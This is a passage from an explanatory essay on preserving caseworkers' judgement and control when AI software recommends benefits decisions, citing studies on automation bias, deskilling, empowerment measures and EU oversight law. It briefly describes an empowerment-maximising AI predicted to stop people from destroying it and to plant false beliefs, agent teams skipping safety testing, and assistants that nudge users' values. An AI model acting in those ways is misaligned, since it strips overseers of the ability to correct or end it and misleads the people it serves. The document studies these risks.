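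The first clause specifies who judges the evidence but doesn't list what counts as good evidence, so she can still excuse an applicant whose house flooded. Buijsman and colleagues proposed the warning in clause 6. They expect it to help people notice when AI is likely to fail, but acknowledge that evidence is still lacking. With the invented timings used earlier, she can judge every file only if the quota is 37 or fewer.

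Managers will object that they need her to clear 60. They could hire more caseworkers or let the software finish some files without her. Whether they should do that depends on how people and software can best share the work.

### Correcting the software or doing separate work

In a common arrangement, the person has the same task as the AI and must correct its mistakes. Buijsman and colleagues advise against this where there is an alternative. The AI's mistakes are hard to spot, and if they are also rare, the person's attention wanders and she gets less practice. They prefer to give her a separate task that complements the AI's.

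In a 2023 study by Candelon and colleagues of the Boston Consulting Group, consultants had a language model write the first draft of a report. The quality of their problem-solving was 23% lower than that of consultants who wrote unaided. Language models have improved a great deal since then, so the size of that drop is probably out of date. The study is evidence against having people edit a model's drafts, but it didn't test whether giving the person and the model separate tasks would have worked better.

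Their second case is driving. People who trust a self-driving car more take longer to react when they have to. Some cars instead leave the driving to the driver and give haptic feedback, nudging the steering wheel or changing the pressure in the pedal to suggest a better course. Buijsman and colleagues report that these aids don't slow drivers' reactions, but they give no figures and cite no study, so the claim is only plausible. Haptic feedback is also an odd example of separate work, since the driver and the car both act on the same wheel.

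Breast screening provides much better evidence. Two radiologists normally read each mammogram. In *Artificial Intelligence for Breast Cancer Detection in Screening Mammography in Sweden*, Dembrower and four colleagues (2023) had two radiologists and an AI system read every mammogram without seeing each other's conclusions, so they could work out what any combination of readers would have found. The trial covered 55,581 women at a Stockholm hospital, according to Physician's Weekly (2023). *The Future of Breast Cancer Organized Screening Program Through Artificial Intelligence*, a review, reports that one radiologist plus the AI detected 261 cancers, while two radiologists detected 250. The ratio was 1.04, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.00 to 1.09, so replacing one radiologist with the AI did not reduce detection and may have raised it slightly.

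Karolinska Institutet (2023) reports that the hospital began using AI in its screening in June 2023, and that the software's developer, Lunit, helped fund the trial. The trial measured how many cancers the readers found, but didn't test whether radiologists who work this way for years keep their skill or have more say over their work.

Another Swedish trial shows that sharing a task can work well too. The AI sorted mammograms by risk, sent the low-risk ones to one radiologist and the high-risk ones to two, and marked suspicious areas. The same review reports that, in early results from 80,033 women, screening with the AI detected 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.1 without it, and radiologists had 44.3% less reading to do. Later results from 100,000 women showed 12% fewer cancer diagnoses in the following years, according to Human Progress' *AI use in breast cancer screening cuts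 rate of later diagnosis*. So people don't always need to work separately from the AI to get good results. The case for separate work is stronger when a person's role is to catch the AI's mistakes, because she can do that only if she doesn't make the same ones.

Ghanem expresses this point as a formula. Let *b* be the chance that the AI makes an error on a given case, and *t* the chance that the checker misses the error. The share of cases in which an error gets past both is then:

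average of *b* × average of *t* + covariance of *b* and *t*

The covariance is positive if both tend to fail on the same cases. Suppose half the caseworker's files are easy and half are hard. The software errs on 1% of the easy files and 9% of the hard ones, and she misses 10% of its errors on easy files and 30% on hard ones. Then 1.4% of files will go out wrong, rather than the 1% given by multiplying the average rates of 5% and 20%, because the software makes most of its errors on the files where she is most likely to miss them. Reading its ranking first is likely to make this worse because, as Ghanem points out, a reviewer who has already seen the machine's verdict is no longer independent of it. This is the reason for the second clause of her specification.

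The office could therefore let the software grant straightforward claims without review and give the caseworker every file in which it would refuse or ask for more evidence. If 23 of each day's 60 files are straightforward grants, she has time to judge the other 37. Nobody would check for claims that the software wrongly granted, and the public would pay for those. But no applicant would lose money unless the caseworker had judged the file.

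The office would also need a way to settle disagreements between the caseworker and the software. *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening* describes how two radiologists at Karolinska University Hospital discuss any mammogram that either reader has flagged, then decide whether to call the woman back. If a busy supervisor settles disagreements by siding with the software, the caseworker's separate reading makes no difference.

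### Naming one person to answer for the whole

When people divide up a job, each may do their own part properly while nobody checks whether the whole thing works. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) studied this problem in teams of AI agents. In one task, the agents had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 a patient or less, but no program could do both. In some runs a single agent did everything, and in others a manager agent divided the job among eight more agents running on the same model.

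The teams' programs caught a smaller share of sepsis cases than a single agent's did. The gap was about 59 percentage points with Anthropic's Mythos Preview model, about 35 with two other models, and no more than 5 with the two weakest. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program, to notice that it was missing patients, and to fix it if they noticed. These differences accounted for 84% of the gap.

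Naming one agent as safety lead and allowing it to change any part of the program raised the share of cases caught by an average of 26 percentage points compared with an ordinary team. The average gain was 32 points when the manager agent also wrote a safety document for everyone. Telling every agent that it was personally responsible for safety didn't reliably help, and neither did having the agents review one another's work. A second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, gave similar but less consistent results.

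The same may be true of people, since psychologists first described this diffusion of responsibility in human bystanders. But Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Anthropic's Claude models. An AI agent that receives authority in its instructions can use it without worrying about its next appraisal. A caseworker named "fairness lead" may still have the same quota and no power over the software, and her colleagues may check less carefully because fairness is now her job. The study also measured how cautious the programs were, not how much control any agent had. An office that adopts the idea should include the safety lead's power to change any part of the work, because the title alone would only show people whom to blame.

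### Counting influence in bits

An office can give the caseworker the right to override and then reverse most of her overrides. Empowerment is a measure of how much her choices affect what happens next. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced it in 2005 as the channel capacity from actions to outcomes, which is the most information that a choice of action could carry into the outcome. Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, give the formula, which in simplified notation is:

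empowerment = max over *p*(*a*) of *I*(*A*; *O*)

Here *A* is her action, *O* is the outcome, and *p*(*a*) is how often she takes each action. The mutual information *I*(*A*; *O*) is how much knowing her action reduces our uncertainty about the outcome. To take the maximum, we choose the mixture of actions that makes this reduction largest, whether or not she acts that way in practice.

If she can approve or override each recommendation, and her override always stands, her action settles the outcome. The information it carries therefore equals the uncertainty about the outcome before she acts. That uncertainty peaks at 1 bit, the same as for a fair coin toss, when she overrides half the time, so her empowerment is 1 bit per file.

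Now suppose that supervisors reverse nine overrides in ten. If she approves, the recommendation stands. If she overrides, it still stands nine times in ten. Engineers call this a Z-channel, because only one of the two inputs can go astray. If she overrides a share *q* of her files, the information her choice carries is:

*h*(0.1*q*) − *q* × *h*(0.1), where *h*(*x*) = −*x* log₂ *x* − (1 − *x*) log₂(1 − *x*)

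The first term is the uncertainty about the outcome before we know her action, and the second is the uncertainty that remains once we know it. The difference is largest when *q* is about 0.37, at 0.2284 − 0.1735, or about 0.055 bits. The standard formula for a Z-channel, log₂(1 + 0.1 × 0.9⁹), gives the same answer. Over 60 files, her influence falls from 60 bits to about 3.3. Her overrides succeed a tenth as often as before, but her influence falls to about an eighteenth of what it was, because a failed override leads to the same letter as an approval.

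The maximum describes what she could do. Ellis and colleagues also use "effective empowerment", which is the mutual information given how a person actually behaves. The table shows both for a range of offices. The last column assumes that she overrides one file in 20.

| Share of overrides that stand | Empowerment, bits per file | Effective empowerment, bits per file |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1 | 0.29 |
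| Nine in ten | 0.76 | 0.24 |
| Half | 0.32 | 0.12 |
| One in ten | 0.055 | 0.022 |
| None | 0 | 0 |

The last row describes the office that quietly passes each overridden file to other staff until somebody approves it. If we count the caseworker's three possible decisions separately (grant, ask for more evidence, refuse), an office that always followed her would give her log₂ 3, or about 1.58, bits of influence per file.

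An office can estimate these figures from its records if its staff override fairly often. The records in Joan's office wouldn't help, because she approves everything. Her effective empowerment is therefore zero, and nobody knows what would happen if she tried an override.

### What the count leaves out

A caseworker who tossed a coin for every file would have an effective empowerment of 1 bit, the maximum, if her decisions always stood. A careful colleague who overrode only the one recommendation in 20 that was wrong would have 0.29 bits. Effective empowerment should therefore not be a target for staff, because it measures how far the office lets their decisions take effect, not how good those decisions are.

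The empowerment formula also leaves out the stakes of a choice. Choosing between two typefaces for the office's letters counts as 1 bit, the same as deciding whether a family can pay its rent. Joan's values and her reasons for approving aren't in the formula either, so her rigged training would not lower her empowerment.

A measure of influence can also leave out penalties. Buijsman and colleagues describe NarxCare, a system that predicts whether a patient asking for opioids may be addicted. Doctors who prescribe more than it advises are labelled overprescribers and risk losing their licences. A doctor's prescription may still go through every time, so if the outcome we measure is whether the patient gets the drug, the doctor would have a full bit of influence despite the penalties.

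Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, object that channel capacity does not reflect whether people can attain goals, their mistakes, or how power is shared among several people. They propose instead to estimate, for each goal a person might have, the probability that she would attain it if she tried. They then raise each probability to a power greater than 1 (they favour squaring), add up the results, and take the logarithm to base 2. Someone who can be sure of attaining any one of *k* goals still has log₂ *k* bits, as with channel capacity, but unreliable options count for less.

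The caseworker has two possible goals, that the recommendation stands or that it falls. If her overrides always succeed, she has log₂(1² + 1²) = 1 bit. If one in ten succeeds, she has log₂(1² + 0.1²), or about 0.014 bits, roughly a quarter of the Z-channel figure. These calculations leave out a discount that Heitzig and Potham apply to delays. This measure seems closer to what matters to her, since an override that will almost certainly fail is of little use to an applicant. But it gives every possible goal the same weight, so it still can't distinguish influence over the rent from influence over the typeface.

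### Penalising the loss of goals

To account for stakes, somebody has to decide how much each goal is worth. Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023), in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, include such weights in their definition of how AI can preserve people's agency. They worry that an AI that does exactly what people intend could succeed by changing their intentions, because people with few and predictable wants are easier to satisfy. They therefore want designers to score an action's effect on people's future goals separately from how well it serves their present ones.

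In their definition, each of a person's available goals has a value, *f*, which reflects both its contribution to her long-term well-being and her ability to achieve it. The agency score of an action, for one person, is:

sum over goals of *U* × (*f* after the action)

*U* is 1 for a goal that kept or gained value, and ζ, a penalty factor, for a goal that lost value. The full version adds up the scores of everyone affected. The AI then chooses the action with the highest sum of expected human approval and the agency score.

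Suppose the caseworker has two goals, clearing her queue and giving applicants a proper hearing, each worth 5. A software update would raise the first to 9 and cut the second to 2. Without a penalty, the total rises from 10 to 11 and the update looks like an improvement. With a penalty factor of 0.5, the total is 9 + 0.5 × 2, or 10, so the update is no better than leaving things alone.

The formula doesn't penalise the complete loss of a goal, because the goal's value is then zero, and zero times any penalty factor ζ is still zero. If the update raised the first goal to 11 and destroyed the second, the total would be 11 whatever the value of ζ. This is a serious flaw because Mitelut and colleagues wanted to allow for losses that no gain could make up for, but designers could repair it by penalising the size of the loss instead of scaling the value that remains.

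It is harder to settle who decides what a person's goals are worth. Mitelut and colleagues think AI systems must increasingly make these evaluations, because people will be unable to foresee the effects of very complex actions. AI may have to do the forecasting, but if it also decides which of a person's goals contribute to her well-being, it is running her life for her, which violates the working standard of autonomy. For the near term, they make the safer suggestion that AI systems check their proposals against rights people have already agreed on, such as those in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights.

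They also ran a simulation to show how well-meant advice can remove options. A simulated person repeatedly chose among four actions that were equally rewarding on average. In one version, the value she placed on each action drifted at random, and after 10,000 steps she was still choosing all four. In another, an AI also recommended whichever action it expected her to value most, and each recommendation made that action slightly more attractive to her. This effect was 1/200 the size of the random changes, but she ended up choosing one action almost all the time.

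So small a nudge matters partly because nudges in the same direction add up, while random steps mostly cancel out. After 10,000 random steps of size 1, a value is typically about 100 from where it started. Ten thousand nudges of size 0.005 in the same direction move it by 50. The AI also kept favouring whatever it had already made more attractive. When the researchers put a hard limit on how far the AI could shift any value, the person kept her options, a result they call trivial.

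The simulation had no human subjects, and it assumed that recommendations change what people value. Whether they do so in an office would have to be tested. If they do, the simulation suggests that a caseworker might not notice, because each nudge would be too small to distinguish from her ordinary changes of mind.

### Training an assistant to stop at the important choice

Some researchers now use empowerment as a training objective, so that an AI system learns to increase a person's influence without having to guess what she wants. Ellis and colleagues applied this to assistants that suggest code as a programmer types. These assistants often write a long block that starts well but then relies on a wrong assumption, which the programmer has to find and fix.

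The Empower method cuts off an existing program at a random point and uses a language model to estimate how predictable the next stretch of code is. It then trains the assistant to write the longest stretch that is still predictable enough, and to stop there. The assistant learns to fill in the routine parts and return control to the programmer where the program could go several ways. In tests with a language model playing the programmer, this nearly tripled the success rate on hard problems compared with a more conventionally trained assistant.

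They also ran a study with 18 people, each of whom used both the Empower assistant and an untrained one limited to short suggestions. Fourteen of the 18 said they preferred Empower. It made fewer suggestions (about 208 per person against 333), and they were about half as long. People accepted 8.1% of them, compared with 6.2% of the other assistant's, and later deleted less of what they had accepted. This is good evidence that people like an assistant that stops at the right point, though the sample was small and all the tasks were competition-style puzzles.

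Predictable actions can still be important, however. Ellis and colleagues expect that assistants trained this way could also take actions automatically when a person would predictably take them. Joan predictably approves every file. An assistant trained to handle whatever is predictable would approve them for her, and her office would lose any remaining chance that she would notice a bad one. Ruth is predictable at five o'clock because she is tired, so an assistant would be copying a habit she rejects. Before an office hands over the predictable part of a job, it should ask its staff whether they endorse the habits the assistant would copy.

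Teaching someone is another way to increase her influence. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), a set of tests for AI assistants, includes questions from users who ask for guidance but not the answer, and gives high scores to assistants that help without giving it. Training an assistant only to save the caseworker's time would not particularly encourage it to help her in this way.

### Helping one person at another's expense

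An assistant that increases one person's influence may reduce someone else's, even if it has no information about that other person. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a manager's scheduling assistant that keeps reserving the few meeting rooms, so the rest of the team can't arrange their own work.

The researchers tested this in simulated worlds, which were five-by-five grids with walls and movable boxes. A user and a bystander each tried to reach a series of goals while an assistant, trained to help only the user, moved boxes. The researchers counted the bystander as disempowered if their effective empowerment was lower than with an assistant that acted at random. The share of worlds where this happened ranged from 27% to 96% across different kinds of assistant.

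The result depended heavily on the assistant's objective. In one version, where the assistant could also freeze the bystander for three steps, an assistant that inferred the user's goal and pursued it disempowered the bystander in 96% of worlds, while one that maximised the user's empowerment did so in 27%. Yang and colleagues suggest that the first assistant treated the bystander's movements as interference, whereas the second had already allowed for random movement when it estimated the user's options.

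The researchers also trained an assistant to maximise the sum of both people's empowerment. Among 106 worlds in which the original assistant had disempowered the bystander, the new one increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% and made no significant difference in the rest. The user achieved fewer goals as a result.

A benefits office is very different from a grid world, but it has an obvious bystander in the applicant. If an assistant learned to keep the caseworker's options open, asking for more evidence would do that very well, since she could still grant or refuse the claim later. Meanwhile, the applicant would be collecting bank statements and waiting for the rent money. The caseworker's role exists for the applicant's benefit, so it isn't worth increasing her influence by delaying the applicant's claim.

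Heitzig and Potham designed their objective partly for conflicts like this. An AI system following it would add up people's power, giving more weight to those who have least, with a parameter ξ setting how strongly it favors them. When ξ is 2, no gain for three caseworkers who have 1 bit of power each can make up for taking away the only bit an applicant has, which is the applicant's last real choice.

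Their work is theoretical, and they derive the system's likely behaviour from simple mathematical models. Much of that behaviour is attractive. The system would ask people to confirm orders they might have given by mistake, avoid offering more options than they could handle, and make binding promises so that they could plan. But it might also give people false beliefs about one another if those beliefs helped them to coordinate. That could raise their measured power while undermining the authenticity of their choices.

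The same models predict that the system would usually let people pause it but would prevent them from destroying it, because permanently losing its help would reduce their power. The ability to end an arrangement is one of the powers that distinguish someone who uses a system from someone who is merely part of it. A system that maximised people's power by this measure would therefore tend to take away their ability to end the arrangement.

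## How to check that the person can still judge

Even if an office lets every override stand, which gives the caseworker a full bit of influence over each file, she might still override the wrong recommendations. To use her influence well, she has to be able to tell a sound recommendation from a bad one. She may be unable to because nothing on her screen shows that the software has gone wrong. She may also have lost the skill of assessing claims after months of not using it, or never have learned it.

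### Missing failure signals

Most tools show when they are broken. Buijsman and colleagues give the example of a shovel, whose damage the user can see or feel. More complicated machines have known signs of failure that people can learn. Radiologists know that an MRI scan will be inaccurate if the patient doesn't hold their breath, so they watch for breathing and pause the scan. Pilots memorise what to do when each warning light comes on. In the Boeing 737 Max accidents, a serious design error left the pilots not knowing what was failing or how to correct it.

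AI systems rarely come with such signals. They become less reliable on inputs unlike the data they learned from. For example, an image classifier that relies too much on colour may label other bright yellow objects as bananas. Users often can't tell which inputs differ from that data, and a wrongful refusal looks much like a correct one on the caseworker's screen. Confidence scores only partly help, because a tiny change to an input can make a system give a wildly wrong answer with high confidence.

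By the 1990s, psychologists were writing about automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's output without enough scrutiny. *The Silent Cost of Artificial Intelligence Assistance* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) cites older findings that people who took over from an automated process were slower and made more mistakes. More recent experiments measure what people do when a chatbot gives them a wrong answer.

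### Cognitive surrender

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) uses the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI system's answer with minimal scrutiny. In its first experiment, 359 people each tried seven puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. About a third worked alone, and the rest could consult a chatbot. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong one to others.

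People working alone got 45.8% of the puzzles right. People with the chatbot got 71.0% right when its answer was correct and 31.5% right when its answer was wrong. When they consulted it, they followed 92.7% of its correct answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones. They were more confident than the people working alone (77% against 65%), although about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong.

The researchers planted the chatbot's errors, so it matters little that it ran on GPT-4o, which is now an old model. A fairer objection is that real products are wrong much less often, so people had reason to expect better. Shaw and Nave accept that deferring to a more accurate system can be sensible. Still, anyone could have checked these answers by working through the puzzle.

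AI advice also makes people less willing to admit ignorance. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) asked participants about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and let them decline to answer. In one of five experiments, people without AI declined 44% of the questions, while people who could request AI advice, which was always wrong, declined 3%. In another, the advice appeared unrequested, and the rate fell from 35% to 1%. It rose only to 7% when participants received small payments for right answers and penalties for wrong ones.

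Participants couldn't check these answers and may have assumed that an AI system would know about films, so the experiments are weaker evidence of carelessness than the puzzles are. But they are directly relevant to the caseworker, whose option to "ask for more evidence" is equivalent to "I don't know". If the ranking puts a grant or a refusal first, she may stop querying claims that she would have queried on her own.

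She may not learn from experience that the software is unreliable, either. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people discuss five questions with an AI assistant. When participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, an assistant that had always been right persuaded them 67% of the time, and one that had always been wrong persuaded them 21% of the time. Without this feedback, the assistant that had always been right persuaded them 38% of the time, and the one that had always been wrong 48%. The questions were hard, so people had few grounds for suspicion, and an experienced caseworker would have more. But her feedback comes mainly from appeals, which may take months and cover only the decisions that applicants contest.

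### Skills that fade or never form

The best-known evidence that AI erodes an existing skill comes from colonoscopy. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) reviews a study by Budzyń and colleagues at four Polish centres that introduced software for spotting growths in late 2021. The study compared colonoscopies done without the software in the three months before it was introduced with those done without it in the three months after. It covered 1,443 procedures by 19 doctors, each of whom had already done more than 2,000. The doctors found adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of procedures before the introduction and 22.4% after (95% confidence interval for the drop, 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points).

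The study wasn't randomised, and the patients in the two periods differed somewhat. It also didn't report how long doctors spent looking, which affects how much they find. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found no other direct evidence of deskilling among clinicians and treats the study's result as an early signal.

A Norwegian trial did not find the same decline. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 procedures before, during and after a period with AI. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of procedures before the AI was introduced and 27.2% after it was removed. Among inexperienced doctors, the rate rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with the AI and was 36.3% afterwards, not significantly different from their starting rate.

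Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other patients, whereas the Norwegians had stopped, so any deskilling might be temporary. Or the experienced Norwegians may never have relied much on the software, since they found no more polyps with it than without it. Their result also doesn't rule out a modest loss. Their odds of finding a polyp afterwards could have been between 24% lower and 12% higher, while the estimate for the Polish doctors was between 11% and 47% lower. Deskilling among experienced doctors is therefore plausible but not established.

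The evidence is better that AI can stop people learning a skill in the first place. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) randomly assigned 52 programmers to learn an unfamiliar code library with or without an AI assistant. Everyone then took a 27-point quiz without AI. The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on average, and had not completed the coding tasks significantly faster. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code, the skill a person needs most when checking an AI system's work. Shen and Tamkin think the group without AI learned more because they ran into more errors and had to fix them.

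How people used the assistant seems to affect how much they learned. Four programmers who had it write everything averaged 39% on the quiz and took 19.5 minutes on the tasks, while seven who asked it only about concepts averaged 65% and took 22 minutes. These groups were very small, and people chose their own approach, so the more diligent may have asked better questions. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), an experiment with logic puzzles, also links weaker learning to assistance that replaces a person's own reasoning.

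AI doesn't always harm training. In a retrospective study of only six endoscopists, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) found that those who had trained with AI did better on later quality measures than those trained conventionally.

### Skills a person can afford to lose

In Plato's *Phaedrus*, Socrates warns that writing will make people forgetful. Later generations worried about printing, calculators and search engines, but none of these caused the collapse of human ability that critics feared. Heavy users of satellite navigation seem to have poorer spatial memory, but a driver who only wants to reach her sister's house may not mind. She still decides where to go, as does the rider in a driverless taxi. The device is dependable, and she can see whether she has arrived.

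Margondai and colleagues give three reasons to think AI differs from earlier tools. Writing and calculators each replaced one limited function, whereas AI can replace judgement. Companies often design AI products to keep people using them. Many AI systems also adapt to their users, which calculators don't. The second and third reasons depend on the product and might not apply to software bought by a benefits office. The first is more persuasive, because someone who hands over her judgement may also lose the ability to notice when the tool is wrong.

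The caseworker can therefore safely forget how to calculate a weekly payment if the software does it dependably and somebody audits the sums. But she needs to remember how to decide whether a self-employed applicant's accounts are credible, because she uses that skill to know when to override the software, and there is no dependable way to check the answer apart from the judgement of people like her. She also needs to keep any skill she would have to use at short notice. Relearning a skill is usually faster than learning it the first time, but an applicant about to lose their home can't wait for her to do it.

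### Why a low override rate proves nothing

Managers may want to check her competence by counting her overrides. Let *e* be the share of recommendations that are wrong, *c* the share of wrong ones she overrides, and *f* the share of correct ones she overrides. Then:

override rate = *e* × *c* + (1 − *e*) × *f*

A single rate is compatible with very different values of *c*, which is the number that matters most to applicants. Each invented caseworker in this table overrides 2% of 1,000 files:

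| Caseworker | Wrong recommendations | Wrong ones she overrides | Wrong ones she lets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches every error | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Catches one error in five | 100 | 20 | 80 |
| Overrides files at random | 20 | 0.4 on average | 19.6 |

A higher override rate doesn't necessarily mean that people are catching more errors. Participants in Shaw and Nave's first experiment overrode 20.2% of wrong answers and 7.3% of correct ones. If caseworkers did the same with software that was wrong 5% of the time, they would override it on about 8% of files. They would look vigilant because that is more than the software's error rate. But they would miss about four in five errors, and most of their overrides would replace a correct recommendation with a wrong one.

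The office needs to know the software's error rate to interpret her override rate. Appeals won't reveal it, because many people with good cases never appeal and nobody appeals against a mistaken grant. The office could instead have two experienced colleagues judge a random sample of files without seeing the software's ranking.

### Planted errors and unaided trials

The office can measure *c* directly by planting errors. It takes old files whose correct outcome is settled, attaches a wrong recommendation to each, and mixes them into Ruth's queue without sending any letters. It should also plant settled files with correct recommendations, or she could get a perfect score by overriding everything. The wrong recommendations should resemble mistakes the software really makes, and they should arrive at different times of day, because she might catch fewer at five than at ten in the morning.

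Under the role specification set out earlier, the caseworker records her own view before she sees the ranking, which helps explain why she misses any planted error. If her first view was right and she switched to the wrong recommendation, she can assess claims but defers to the software. If her first view was already wrong, she needs training or more time.

A small test gives only a rough estimate. If the caseworker catches 16 of 20 planted errors, her true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 56% to 94%, so managers shouldn't rank staff by one month's results. With the invented timings used earlier, one planted error a day would also take up to 27 minutes of her time, and her quota would have to fall from 37 files to 35. Staff should know that the office plants errors, but not which files contain them. Using the results to punish staff would give managers another power over them.

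Unaided trials test whether she could do the work without the software, which her ordinary output can't show. In *When the Scaffold Stays On*, a study of 10,419 users of a competitive programming site, Yao (2026) points out that two people can produce the same AI-assisted work while differing in skill. Yao's results suggest that supervised contests that prohibit AI reveal that difference. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) argues more generally that current data on AI at work mostly record how people use their existing skills, and rarely whether they are gaining new ones.

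The colonoscopy studies suggest that the office should test her before the software arrives, then every few months while she is still using it on other files. The decline in Poland appeared while doctors were still using AI for other colonoscopies. The office should also switch the software off for each test rather than just tell her not to use it, because in one of Shen and Tamkin's pilot studies, 35% of the people told not to use AI used it anyway.

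### Warnings, practice and taking back control

The caseworker's role specification includes a warning about unusual files, which would supply some of the missing failure signal. Its usefulness depends on how often it is wrong. Suppose it flags 80% of wrong recommendations and 10% of correct ones. If 50 of 1,000 recommendations are wrong, it flags 135 files, and 40 of those contain errors. That would help her decide where to look first, but the other ten errors would carry no flag, and she might read those files less carefully than before. False alarms are also tiring, as some of the Norwegian doctors found with their software's markings.

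The evidence for feedback is stronger. In another of Shaw and Nave's experiments, some participants earned money for correct answers and got immediate feedback on each answer. They overrode 42.3% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20.0% in the control group, and followed slightly more of its correct ones. This suggests they were better at telling good advice from bad, not just more suspicious, though they still accepted most of the bad advice. The experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the money and how much from the feedback. An office could provide similar feedback by showing the caseworker the right answer as soon as she finishes a planted file.

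Scheduled practice without the software should help preserve skills, but these studies didn't test it as a remedy. It can also harm the people whose cases staff practise on. Zhou cites an analysis of 44 randomised trials in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7% of colonoscopies with AI and 36.7% without it. A patient examined on a practice day might go home with a growth that the software would have caught. Caseworkers can avoid this by practising on settled files.

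Taking back control also needs planning. Margondai and colleagues distinguish a person's attention, which she can recover within a session if she has less to take in, from her competence, which takes sustained practice to rebuild. They argue that responsibility should return to her only once she has shown that she can do the task, and that developers and deployers should share it until then. Their model is theoretical, but the advice is sensible. Suppose the software has been granting 23 of each caseworker's 60 daily files without review, and the office suspends it. Each caseworker can still judge only 37 a day, so after a five-day week 115 of her applicants are waiting. The office needs to arrange reserve staff or a rule allowing provisional payments before the software fails.

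### Meaningful human control and Article 14

"Meaningful human control" is the usual name for oversight that amounts to more than a formal right to intervene. Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, trace the phrase to a campaign group's 2013 report on British weapons, from which it spread to United Nations debates about autonomous weapons. The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven later based a theory of it on the idea that people are responsible for an action if it came from a process that responds to reasons and that they accept as their own. Liu and Xu's version requires that people understand how the system reaches its decisions, can intervene effectively, and can trace responsibility for the result to someone. The term still has no agreed definition.

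Margondai and colleagues object that such accounts assume people can always take control, when that ability can decline through disuse. Planted errors and unaided trials address this by measuring the ability. Another difficulty is that the human in control need not be the caseworker. If her managers understand the software, can correct it and answer for its results, the office may have meaningful human control even though she approves whatever appears on her screen.

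Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act turns some of these ideas into law for high-risk systems, which include software that public authorities use to assess eligibility for benefits. Suppliers must provide a system in a form that enables its overseers, "as appropriate and proportionate", to understand what it can and can't do, monitor it for problems, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. Another article requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. The stated aim of oversight is to reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, so any protection for the overseer's autonomy is a by-product.

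Article 14 also requires overseers to be able to "remain aware" of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, describe this as an attempt to "de-bias" human oversight through law. Awareness is a weak requirement, because a caseworker could learn all about automation bias in training and still have no way of telling which of today's 60 recommendations is wrong.

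These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review reports that an amending regulation, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, which would include the benefits software. FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation, lists human oversight among the postponed duties and gives 2 August 2028 as the new date for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. An office that starts planting errors now would have more than a year of results by December 2027 to show whether its overseers catch the software's mistakes.

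## How to check that the values are still the person's own

Suppose the caseworker catches every planted error. The office then knows that she can assess a claim, but some of her decisions also depend on what she thinks is fair. When an applicant misses a deadline because he was looking after a sick parent, she has to decide how much that excuse should count. A year ago she accepted most such excuses. The software usually recommends refusing these claims, and now she refuses most of them too, even though she records her view before she sees the ranking.

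Every value has outside causes, so the software's influence on the caseworker is not an objection by itself. She may have learned her earlier leniency from a kind supervisor. Cosmos Institute's *Is algorithmic mediation always bad for autonomy?* points out that people have always lived within structures that shape their choices, such as laws, schools and markets. It argues that AI that produces ready-made judgements is more worrying, because people then practise selecting answers and get less practice working them out. We need some way to tell whether the caseworker has changed her mind or only picked up a habit.

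### Being able to notice a change

Buijsman and colleagues propose, as a minimum condition, that a person must be able, at least in principle, to become aware that her values have shifted. They appeal to her practical identity, the central commitments that shape how she sees the world and decides what to do. If she can't notice a new value, she can't judge whether it fits that identity, and so can't accept or reject it. They think inauthentic values are harder to detect and repair than lost skills, partly because the person may then hold two inconsistent sets of values.

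The condition is plausible but weak. Suppose the caseworker notices she has become stricter and is pleased, because she now thinks she used to be soft. She meets the condition, but her approval doesn't prove much, because she is judging the change by the stricter standards it gave her. *Situating Vulnerability* likewise warns that someone who has gradually handed over her judgement may be entirely satisfied. It recommends examining how she reached her decisions, including whether she had real alternatives and could have disagreed.

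She could have become stricter in at least two ways. She might have read a run of appeal decisions and concluded that her leniency was unfair to people who had applied on time. Or she might have seen "refuse" at the top of several thousand files and got used to it. She could welcome the change in either case, so she also needs to know its cause, which is the subject of Christman's historical test. If she learns how the ranking affected her, rereads some old files and still thinks she was too lenient, the stricter standard is her own, even though software prompted it.

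The words "in principle" also make the condition too easy to meet. The caseworker could discover the change by comparing this year's decisions with last year's, but she may never do so. A useful check has to make that comparison happen.

### A study of 1.5 million conversations

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for signs of this problem in 1.5 million conversations that consumers had with Anthropic's assistant Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. They call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that:

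1. her beliefs about reality are inaccurate;
2. her value judgements are inauthentic;
3. her actions don't match her values.

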